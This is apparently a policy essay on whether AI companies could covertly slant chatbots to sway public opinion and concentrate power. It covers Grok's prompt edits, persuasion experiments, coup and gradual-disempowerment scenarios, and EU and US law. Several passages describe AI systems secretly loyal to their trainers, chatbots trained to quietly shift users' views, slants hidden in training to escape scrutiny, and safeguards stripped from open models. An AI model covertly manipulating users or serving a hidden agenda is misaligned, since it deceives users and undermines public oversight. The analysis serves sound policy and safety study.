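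Such a case might be missing from the record because it never happened or because nobody found it. Users discovered the "white genocide" edit quickly because it inserted a conspiracy theory into conversations about baseball. The New York Times could trace Grok's later changes because it had the old prompts, and the shift between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 was visible only in saved conversations. Ordinary mistakes also make deliberate ones harder to spot. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos tested AI answers to questions about the vote and found that more than a third were inaccurate.

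This makes the known cases a poor sample of all the changes companies may have made. Suppose that owners made 10 crude changes and 40 subtle ones, and that outsiders caught 90% of the crude changes but only 10% of the subtle ones. Outsiders would know of nine crude changes and four subtle ones, and might conclude that most changes are crude when 80% were subtle. The real numbers are unknown, and there may be no hidden changes. But people would be unlikely to notice a slant the way they noticed Grok's if the answers stayed on topic and contained only true statements. Users of the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested rated it only slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

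## Could this influence become a catastrophe?

Influence over opinion probably couldn't give a company lasting control of a country by itself. The measured effects are small, and many powerful people would have reasons to resist. The more serious possibility is that influence helps someone who is also gaining control of the economy or the state. A catastrophe here means that a small group makes all the important political decisions, most people have no real say, and this is very hard to reverse.

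### A route to lasting power

In the strongest case for a catastrophe, a company slants its chatbot or feed slightly, which shifts enough votes to decide a close election. The winners then protect the company from regulators and rivals, so it can keep the slant in place. Users hear less about what the company and its allies are doing, and opponents find it harder to organise. Eventually the company or its allies control so much of the economy or the state that they would stay in power even if they lost public support.

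Each step depends on the one before, so modest disagreements about how likely each step is become large disagreements about the outcome. As a made-up example, if each of the four steps had a 30% chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence would be less than 1%. At 70% each, it would be 24%. The overall chance would be higher if a company could try again at the next election, or if a government was already in office and could skip the first two steps.

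### Coups, biased advisers and gradual change

Of the best-known accounts of how AI could concentrate power, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives manipulation the smallest role. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed one leader, or were secretly loyal to whoever trained them, that check would disappear. The plotters might use persuasion to keep other forces from intervening, but they would not need to change the public's mind.

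Public opinion plays a larger part in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It describes "epistemic interference", meaning anything that erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Some of this would be deliberate, such as a lobbying campaign tailored to each member of Congress. Some might be accidental, if a company trained its models in a way that favoured its own interests and nobody checked. 80,000 Hours thinks interference alone probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration of power, but could make it easier to seize power and accumulate wealth.

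The profile includes a story about a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2032 the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models produced for a government council, on systems that Apex built, predict collapse if the merger fails. Most citizens' AI advisers come from one of the two merging companies and argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

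This scenario is more plausible than one that depends on winning over committed voters, because the advisers shift opinion on a technical question that few voters have thought about, and the economic models influence a handful of officials. However, no experiment has tested whether slanted AI advice can change a government's decision.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a catastrophe could happen without anyone plotting it. In their view, economies and governments serve people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve them weakens. Meanwhile, AI companies use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in ways that make them richer still. Each company might only be resisting a rule that would cost it money, as tobacco companies did for decades.

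Whether this loop runs away depends on how much each round returns. Suppose a company has one unit of political influence, uses it to obtain a favourable law, and earns enough from the law to buy *r* more units. If it keeps reinvesting, its total influence approaches:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2 units. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10, and if *r* is 1 or more, it grows without limit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links in the loop exist, but they don't estimate how strong the loop is. So far, the returns seem to have run out well before any company took over. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that past companies were limited by their dependence on human workers and customers, which AI could remove.

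### Small effects and close elections

The oldest objection is that political campaigns hardly change anyone's vote. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of campaigns' effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. The ads moved candidates' ratings by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with the message, the sponsor or the audience. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved views on basic income by the same amount.

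Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply choose their usual party. People also ask Claude for help deciding how to vote most often in these contests. An owner who wanted to influence elections would therefore probably have more success swaying a local referendum or a primary than a presidential race.

Even a very small effect will sometimes decide a result, but an owner can't count on it. In the earlier example, a company whose chatbot served 40% of voters changed the margin by 0.4 points. Suppose that one party's lead in competitive races is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10 points. The push changes the winner only if that party would otherwise have lost by less than 0.4 points:

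0.4 / 20 = 2% of races

In a legislature with 40 competitive seats, the company would gain an average of 0.8 seats and could not choose which ones. That is enough to change control of an evenly divided chamber but not much else. The 0.4-point figure comes from an estimate whose true value could be zero.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, objects that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing views they already hold is harder still. The owner of a popular chatbot mostly avoids the problem of getting attention but still faces the difficulty of changing settled views.

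Models might also add little to what people can already do. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that advertisers, campaigns and governments have spent a long time refining their methods, so a model might not improve on the best human messages. That now looks wrong for conversations, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that models beat champion debaters. It may still be right for advertisements and posts, which people see for a few seconds.

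### Few visible effects so far

If AI persuasion were powerful, there should be some sign of it outside experiments. Tadepalli looked for one in the 2026 US midterms and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the ads had produced a late swing to the Republicans, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

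One campaign also used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, targeting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of an hour or more.

*Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) reports that a field report on the midterms by Harvard's Ash Center had found no standout case by late October of deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) significantly misleading a group of voters. Foreign propagandists have also had little success. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

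The evidence on voter contact and foreign operations is fairly convincing about outsiders. The election results are much weaker evidence, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and AI-generated ads don't test how well chatbots persuade voters. Polling errors of four points would also hide effects as small as the ones in the experiments, so nobody could tell from the results whether a chatbot had changed the margin by 0.4 points.

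More importantly, Tadepalli deliberately excludes the possibility of an AI manipulating recommendations on a platform it controls, so we can learn little from the midterms about what an owner could do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that current models probably don't beat professionals in the real world, but thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. Linch defines persuasion to include building relationships, capturing attention and changing what people believe everyone else thinks, whereas most experiments have tested only arguments.

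### How the early forecasts fared

Several people predicted a larger effect by now. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was cautious at first. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he expected persuasion technology to improve slowly and people's defences to improve with it. He predicted some decline in society's ability to work out what is true, "but not a massive one".

Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* imagined a darker future in which political campaigns in 2024 train models on polls that measure which content moves people toward an opinion, and chatbots earn rewards in training for bringing users round to "better views". By 2026 in the story, the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. Kokotajlo considered the story plausible but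 expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

| Forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI assistants become useful and popular | Correct, with more users than Kokotajlo expected |
| Companies train chatbots to change users' opinions | No confirmed case, though xAI has edited Grok's prompts to change its political answers |
| Campaigns train models on measured changes in opinion | Researchers have done this in experiments, but there is no confirmed case of a campaign doing it |
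| Left and right use separate internets | Partly correct: Bluesky and Truth Social exist, but many people on the left still use X |
| China censors and steers with AI | Largely correct about censorship; the effect on opinion is unknown |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged Kokotajlo's essay remarkably accurate overall but listed the rise of AI propaganda among its misses. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says "I basically missed this", but adds that his uncertainty is huge because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. The effect might be negligible or as large as he predicted.

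Kokotajlo gives two explanations for why his prediction was wrong. Technology companies stopped openly taking sides and now seem to be hedging between political factions. Training a chatbot to change opinions is also technically difficult, because the company has to measure whether each user's views have changed, which is much harder than measuring whether the user comes back the next day. He recalls someone at OpenAI saying that its product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell upgrades. That is hearsay, but it suggests how a company might adapt its existing methods if it found a good enough measure of opinion.

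Beth Barnes made a different forecast in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She thought the evidence was mixed on whether existing persuasion works, and that persuaders were limited mainly by how much personal attention they could give each person. AI companions, tutors and assistants would remove this limit, so they could have large effects without superhuman skill, although they would take several years to spread. They have spread much as she expected. The large effects haven't appeared in experiments, but no experiment has followed people who have relied on one assistant for years.

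### Would the winners protect the company?

Even if a company's slanted chatbot decided an election, the winners might not reward the company. If it had helped them secretly, it could hardly ask for a favour without admitting what it had done. The admission would give the politicians power over the company and a reason to fear it, since the company could help their opponents next time.

Governments might prefer to take control of the models themselves. The Pentagon has already treated Anthropic's influence over its own models as a security risk. If other governments reason the same way, power over the models could pass from companies to states. That would prevent companies from causing a catastrophe in this way, but it could create another risk, because a government can direct several companies at once.

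AI companies could also gain protection if the government depends on them for money. In the Apex story, they provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032, so it can't afford to harm them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil income and have less need to listen to their citizens. At present, however, the US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's incomes and pay, which gives it a strong reason to care whether they have work.

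Hadshar, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, described a scenario that doesn't depend on close elections in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Elections might continue but gradually stop mattering. Parties would use biased AI systems from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, so every candidate would be acceptable to those companies. Most voters would no longer have jobs and would support whoever offered the best benefits, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. The companies would be influencing which choices voters get, so the small effects found in experiments on voters don't show whether this would work.

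### Rivals, journalists and courts

Competitors, journalists and opposition parties would all gain from exposing a company that slanted its models. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that most people who are powerful today would lose if a small group took over, so they have good reason to stop it. But they would have to notice in time, and rival AI companies might keep quiet about a slant that also suited them.

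Qureshi also objected that people might distrust what an AI tells them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people learned which websites to trust and now believe a good deal of what they read online. If AI systems became obviously unreliable, people might stop using them, which would limit the harm. She worries more about systems that are only somewhat biased, because people would keep using them. She also expects events to move so fast that nobody could keep up without AI to filter the news.

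Hadshar thinks the general public may be a less important check on power than smaller groups such as journalists and judges, which makes the threat easier to picture. We can learn little from experiments on voters about what would happen if the research tools used by a few thousand reporters and court clerks consistently left out the same documents. These professionals check sources, and courts hear lawyers from both sides, but if both legal teams and the judge's clerks relied on the same model, they could all miss the same evidence.

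China is the clearest real case of a state using models to limit what people learn, but it reverses the order of events in the argument, because the Communist Party had controlled the state for more than 70 years before it wrote rules for chatbots. The case is good evidence that an entrenched government can use control of models as a tool, but not that such control can create an entrenched government.

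### Making power permanent

Most past dictatorships have ended, but 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why AI might make one permanent. Strikes lose their power if machines do the work, and uprisings are less likely to succeed against automated security forces. AI systems could also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after he dies. Hadshar adds that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because they had rivals, which a single world power would not have. If several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a deal that permanently divided the world between them, though she doesn't know whether this will be technically possible.

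All these reasons depend on AI that can replace most human workers, including soldiers and police. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in history. AI researchers in a survey cited by 80,000 Hours gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human task by 2047, but put the automation of all occupations at 2116. The large gap between their answers to two similar questions suggests that the survey is a poor guide to timing.

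80,000 Hours also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. Competitors might keep up with the leading company, and existing laws might be good enough. People who wanted to seize power might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn against them.

Manipulation would matter most before automation is complete, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. During that period, someone seeking permanent power has to keep them from acting together. Their opinions matter much less once automation has made their cooperation unnecessary. A fairly small effect on opinion could therefore have lasting results if it delayed resistance for a few critical years.

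### The pull toward expert consensus

Some writers think chatbots are instead improving public debate. Kotran argues that social media rewards whatever gets a reaction, while a chatbot answers the question its user asks. AI companies' most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers. People who turn from a feed to a chatbot should therefore get information from better sources and see less from the political fringe. Kotran credits the idea to a simulation that John Burn-Murdoch published in the Financial Times in March 2026 and to essays by Dan Williams and Dylan Matthews.

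There is some evidence that slanting a model convincingly is hard. Collier observes that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial subjects, apparently because developers train them on similar high-quality texts. A Chinese developer told her that political censorship was a crude outer layer over a model much like any other. xAI has tried to make Grok different, with limited success. If slanting a model is this hard, its owner has less power than feared.

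Kokotajlo replies that the known attempts were clumsy. A company that seriously wanted to win votes for the Republicans would give its chatbot a very slight tilt that outsiders could not see, rather than have it talk about "white genocide". He doesn't believe any company is doing this, partly because no employee has come forward to say so.

The commercial argument is also weaker than it looks. A law firm needs a model that cites real cases, but it loses nothing if the model favours its maker's view of AI regulation. A company can also sell businesses one version and give the public another, as xAI did with Grok in 2025.

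If chatbots do move millions of people toward expert views, that is evidence that a few models can change public opinion. Much of the effect may come from how people treat the machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on harmless questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

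This reaction would help a misleading chatbot as much as an accurate one. A company can also change what users believe experts think, as the slanted chatbot did in Velez and colleagues' side experiment on social media. The pull toward consensus is therefore reassuring when chatbots' makers aim for accuracy, but it offers little protection if they change their aim, because users who have learned to trust a chatbot for good reasons may go on trusting it.

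### Conditions for a catastrophe

The case for catastrophe is much stronger if one government directs every major provider, because competition no longer acts as a check. That government would also already be in office, so it wouldn't need a company to win an election for it. In the Apex story, fear of China leads the United States to bring all its AI development under one secret council. A war or similar emergency seems a more likely cause of such a takeover than a conspiracy among companies.

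The effect on opinion might also be larger than any experiment has measured. Researchers slant one chatbot or one feed, so participants can still hear the other side from friends, newspapers and rival products. A government that controlled the chatbots, the feeds, the search engines and the tools journalists use could remove most of those opposing views. Nobody knows how much larger the effect would then be, and a democratic country could not ethically run an experiment to find out.

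For control to last, the slant would also have to stay hidden or go unpunished, and people would have to lack good alternatives, such as an independent press or open-weight models beyond the government's reach. Finally, the government would have to stop depending on its citizens. A government that directed every chatbot but still needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army could lose power if enough refused.

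## Would limits on access reduce the risk?

Limits on access can make it much harder for one employee to secretly alter a chatbot, but they do little to stop an owner from ordering the change. Some limits could make the problem worse, because if most people lose access to a powerful model, the few who keep it gain a larger advantage.

Each of the main kinds of limit weakens one of the five premises behind the worry about mass manipulation.

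| Limit | Premise it weakens | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change a deployed model | Private alteration | An owner who controls the reviewers |
| What people may use a model for | Motive, because manipulation becomes riskier | A company that writes its own rules |
| What personal data may feed predictions | The effect of each exposure | Anyone who sends everybody the same message |
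| Who may use the most capable models | The effect of each exposure, for those shut out | Everyone who keeps access |

### Who may change a deployed model

The simplest control is a rule that nobody can change a live model alone. Suppose 50 employees can edit a chatbot's system prompt, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a rogue edit in a given year. The chance of at least one rogue edit is:

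1 − 0.999^50 = about 4.9%

If a second employee has to approve every edit, and these reviewers stop nine out of ten rogue edits, the chance of one getting through falls to about 0.5%. But the rule offers almost no protection if the owner wants the edit, because the owner can give orders to both employees or abolish the rule.

Publishing a model's prompt lets outsiders catch problems that reviewers miss. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed it after people pointed it out.

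After the "white genocide" edit that May, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not explain how someone got past the existing controls, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out.

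xAI has kept the promise to publish, but imperfectly. It posted its corrections to Grok's prompts in July 2025, and in November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) described its releases as regular. However, when xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July on old instructions, Willison found that one of the sentences it quoted was missing from the published history. Staff were updating the public copy by hand, and he suggested making the updates automatic. A stricter system would have Grok load its prompt directly from the public file, so that an unpublished edit could not take effect.

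The other two promises are harder to judge. Outsiders can't see whether a second person reviews each edit. The monitoring team may have existed by July, but xAI still took 16 hours to disable Grok that month. The promises also didn't cover Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. It stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without telling anyone, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

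Anthropic also publishes Claude's prompts and logs the changes, although Willison found that the published text leaves out descriptions of the model's tools. The logged changes don't apply to the version businesses build into their own products. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google or Meta, whose assistants reach far more people.

Outsiders can't learn about post-training from a prompt, even a complete one. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that xAI reveals little about its training data or methods. A company that wanted to hide a slant could move it from the prompt into the training. Forcing the company to do so would still be some progress, because training takes more people than editing a prompt, and more of them would have to keep the secret.

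Whether employees would reveal a chatbot's secret political slant depends partly on what happens to those who speak out. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, defined roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. That law would probably not protect an engineer who revealed a secret slant unless the company had also broken a law. Kokotajlo takes employees' silence as a sign that no company is secretly slanting its chatbot, but that silence would be better evidence if speaking out were safer.

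### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulation, whether the person responsible is an outsider or the model's owner. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, launches or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
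3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to decide differently.
4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose half the adults in a small EU country use the same assistant, and the country is about to hold a referendum on taxing AI companies. The assistant's owner adds a hidden instruction to slip true but one-sided remarks against the tax into answers about money, much as Velez and colleagues' assistant did with basic income.

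The first condition clearly holds, and the second probably does because the advocacy is covert. It is not a complete defence that the remarks are true. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if the way it is presented distorts a consumer's decision.

The third condition is harder to meet because the impairment has to go beyond a minor influence, though the owner's aim could count even if the attempt failed. The owner could argue that a sentence or two of true information leaves users fully able to decide for themselves. The tiny effect Velez and colleagues measured would support that argument.

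The fourth condition is probably the greatest obstacle. The main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, though wider harm to society may compound them. Voting against a tax does not obviously harm the voter in any of these ways. A regulator could argue that the country lost money or that its democracy suffered, but the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. So the owner might well not have violated this article, even by secretly trying to change the result of a referendum.

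If the assistant used the same technique to steer people's savings into a fraudulent investment, the harm would be financial and the ban would very probably apply. The ban can also apply when a company intends no harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellness chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The chatbot is illegal if serious harm was reasonably likely and the company took no proper precautions.

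Cohen (2023) argued that the first draft of the AI Act correctly identified hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as features of manipulation, but was poorly designed to stop manipulative AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that lawmakers later broadened the text, but describes the threshold for the ban as high.

Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in summer 2026 made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. These systems should include ChatGPT and Gemini. The office can inspect companies' premises and impose fines. The amendments also banned AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images,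 but did not extend the ban on manipulation to politics.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has a second instrument that fits the referendum example better. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced models can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation", which the code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Distorting a population's beliefs is enough, so nobody has to show that a particular voter lost money or became ill.

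Two of the code's definitions could cover the people in charge of a company that signed it. "Use" of a model includes use by the company itself, and "insider threats" include hostile acts by senior management. The code also lists concentration of power among the risks to consider, and a model's number of users among the possible sources of risk. The number of users matters because even a weak effect can change many minds if it reaches enough people.

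However, the code mostly relies on companies to assess themselves. An owner who had ordered a slant would be poorly placed to assess its danger, and might not regard the order as hostile. The AI Office could ask questions, but it would need some reason to suspect the company.

### US law

In the United States, no federal law specifically forbids the owner of a chatbot from secretly using it to promote a political view. The First Amendment makes such a law difficult to write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform is exercising free speech when it applies its own standards to choose and order other people's posts. It left open whether the same is true when an algorithm only responds to users' behaviour. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to a chatbot's answers, but an owner could argue that a political slant is an editorial choice,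 like a newspaper's.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a company that advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while secretly slanting it. A company that had promised nothing would face less legal risk, so a strict rule against deception could discourage companies from making useful promises. Campaign finance law could also apply if a company coordinated the slant with a federal candidate, because corporations may not contribute to candidates' campaigns.

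State laws leave similar gaps. California forbids using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving voters about whether it is a bot. The law would allow a slanted ChatGPT, because its users know it is a bot. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems designed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, but not those designed to change opinions.

### Companies' own rules

Company rules on political use are stricter than US law, but they mainly restrict customers. OpenAI prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Rules that Anthropic announced in August 2025 allow customers to use Claude for ordinary political work but not to deceive voters or target them for campaigns. A company can use such rules to ban a propagandist's account, but they limit the company itself much less, because it can rewrite them or make an exception. Enforcement may also be patchy, since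 the leading models that Chen and colleagues tested in their first experiment produced arguments for the assigned political position every time.

The largest developers also have frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and a model's ability to act autonomously. It dropped persuasion in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

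Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and pointed to its existing ban on political manipulation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of topics for further research.

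The criteria make sense for weapons, where a single misuse could kill thousands of people. They suit persuasion less well, because its effects are gradual and easy to dismiss until they become irreversible. The ban on political manipulation also doesn't replace testing well, since a company needs to know how persuasive its models are to judge how much a breach would matter. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticizing the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Further training can make a model much more persuasive, so testing only the original model could considerably understate the danger.

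OpenAI has since signed the EU code, which commits it to assess harmful manipulation, a danger it had removed from its own list a few months earlier.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction that September by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and is likely to cause severe harm as a result. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It tests models on human participants and measures how often a model manipulates people and how well the manipulation works.

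| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks persuasion or manipulation | No, after doing so in its first framework | Yes, with an exploratory threshold |
| Main reason | Persuasion doesn't meet its criteria for severe harm | Outsiders could misuse a manipulative model on a large scale |
| Main protection | Rules on use, with safeguards to back them | Security for the weights and safeguards before public release |

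Google DeepMind's threshold is better than none, but it concerns outsiders who misuse or steal a model. The company must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model externally, but not before it uses the model internally. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough protection against misuse by employees. Only models that could greatly speed up AI research get extra measures to stop one person from gaining access alone. The framework therefore largely leaves out the use of a manipulative model by Google's own management.

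### Limits on personal data

Under EU rules that took full effect in October 2025, online political advertisers may target people only with data collected from those people and with their explicit consent. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions or religion, or target anyone more than a year below voting age. Every political ad must also identify its sponsor. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

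These rules could apply to an owner's own messages, because the definition of political advertising includes messages a company produces itself to influence a vote. But the limits on targeting would not stop an owner from giving every user the same slanted answer. The duty to label such messages would make a covert slant illegal, but it would not make the slant easier to detect.

Limits on personal data also remove only a small part of a chatbot's persuasive power. Without personalisation, about 96% of the average effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would have remained. These limits would do more against campaigns for signatures or donations, because such campaigns can easily use records of past conversations to find people who already agree.

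Large platforms in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. This may come too late for long-standing users, whose opinions hardly changed when the experiment on X switched the algorithm off. A feed without profiling might protect new users better if it were the default.

The EU could also weaken its data rules. Proposed changes to the General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law, were still being negotiated after the AI amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

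### Restricting the most capable models

A government could limit the most capable models to licensed companies, or a developer could keep its best model for a few approved customers. Either limit would stop many propagandists from using these models, but it would also strengthen whoever kept access. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, compares this to the history of the printing press. When English authorities controlled who could operate a press, a London guild gained a near-monopoly on printing that lasted almost two centuries.

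The persuasion experiments give a rough idea of the advantage. Suppose two rival campaigns hold the same number of conversations with similar voters. One uses the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved people by 11.8 points. The other uses the small open-weight Llama model that chose the best of 12 replies, which moved them by about 9. If opposing effects cancel point for point, the first campaign gains about 3 points. If the second campaign loses its model and has nothing to replace it, the first gains nearly 12.

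Licensing might still be worthwhile for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one person with such a weapon could do enormous damage. The case for licensing persuasive models is weaker, because their users still need an audience and rivals with similar models can respond.

### The case for and against open weights

Open-weight models are the most direct way to prevent a few companies from controlling who can use AI, because their makers can't take them back once they are released. In late 2026 the best ones, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models, but they may be good enough for political persuasion. In Velez and colleagues' pilot, one open conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 had about two-thirds of the effect of one with Claude Sonnet 5, a newer closed model.

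Peter argues that open weights would let communities shape models around their own values. Retraining a small part of a model costs far less than building one. Soon after DeepSeek's model was released, the American company Perplexity removed much of its censorship through further training. An association of doctors could, for example, adapt a model to answer questions about vaccines from sources the doctors trust.

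Open weights also protect users from changes they aren't told about. If a court downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model's owner can't change its answers just before a trial. The model may still have a slant from its original training, but that slant won't shift with the owner's interests. This may be the strongest argument for open weights as a defence against manipulation by owners, and it applies especially to journalists, judges and officials, whose research tools could influence many other people.

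The main argument against open weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards, a risk Google DeepMind warns of in its framework. Peter concedes that online communities quickly trained open models to answer requests they had originally refused, including ones for bomb recipes. A foreign propagandist could do the same with a model that refused to spread lies. The EU's ban on manipulation applies to open-source systems too, but a regulator can't recall a model from thousands of private computers.

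A developer can also build a slant into a model before releasing it. People who use Chinese open-weight models without retraining them may pass on the makers' censorship. Peter notes that further training can't undo everything a model learned from its original data. If that data left out an event, the model's new owner has to know about the gap before trying to fill it.

### Why downloading a model doesn't bring an audience

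A person who downloads a model as good as ChatGPT doesn't gain ChatGPT's users, or the search engine and social networks through which Google and Meta reach theirs. Most people open an app they already have and see no reason to look for another. The downloaded weights don't include the saved record of a user's past conversations, a place on their home screen or the trust that comes from habit.

Serving a large audience is also expensive. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents in computing for each conversation in 2025. If a charity wanted to offer 10 million people ten conversations a week at that price, the annual cost would be:

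10,000,000 × 10 × 52 × $0.05 = $260 million

Cheaper models would reduce the charity's bill, but it would still have to attract the 10 million people. Open weights therefore do much more to weaken the owners' control over who has a persuasive model than their control over what most people see. Open weights do help smaller companies compete, because a new company can start with a good model and spend its money on finding users.

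### Competition policy

Competition policy addresses the first premise, that a few models reach most people. Breaking up a large AI company would be the most drastic option, but regulators can also stop companies from using one popular product to promote another. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. That December, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival chatbots off WhatsApp.

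Portability could help as well. If users could take their chatbot's memory of them to a rival, as people keep a phone number when they change provider, leaving would be easier. An owner would then have more to lose from a scandal. But users would be handing a detailed record of their lives to a second company, which could use it to predict their behaviour.

None of this would reveal a hidden slant, and five companies under one government would still be open to the same pressure. Merger rules also focus on prices, so they can miss a danger to public debate when the product is free. A competition authority could also consider whether a merger would put a leading chatbot, a search engine and a social network under the same owner. Many countries already apply special rules to media mergers to protect the range of opinions people hear.

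### Publicly owned models

A publicly owned model would have no advertisers or shareholders to please. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with open weights, data and training methods. Outsiders can check what went into it, which they can't do with ChatGPT. Peter suggests that governments could run their own systems to answer voters' questions from approved, up-to-date information.

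Public ownership removes a commercial motive, but it can add a political one. A minister might want the official voting assistant to favor the government, and a governing party could replace managers who objected. Some countries give their public broadcasters long-term funding and independent boards to reduce this danger, and a public AI service would need at least as much protection. It would also have to publish every change to its prompt, sources and training.

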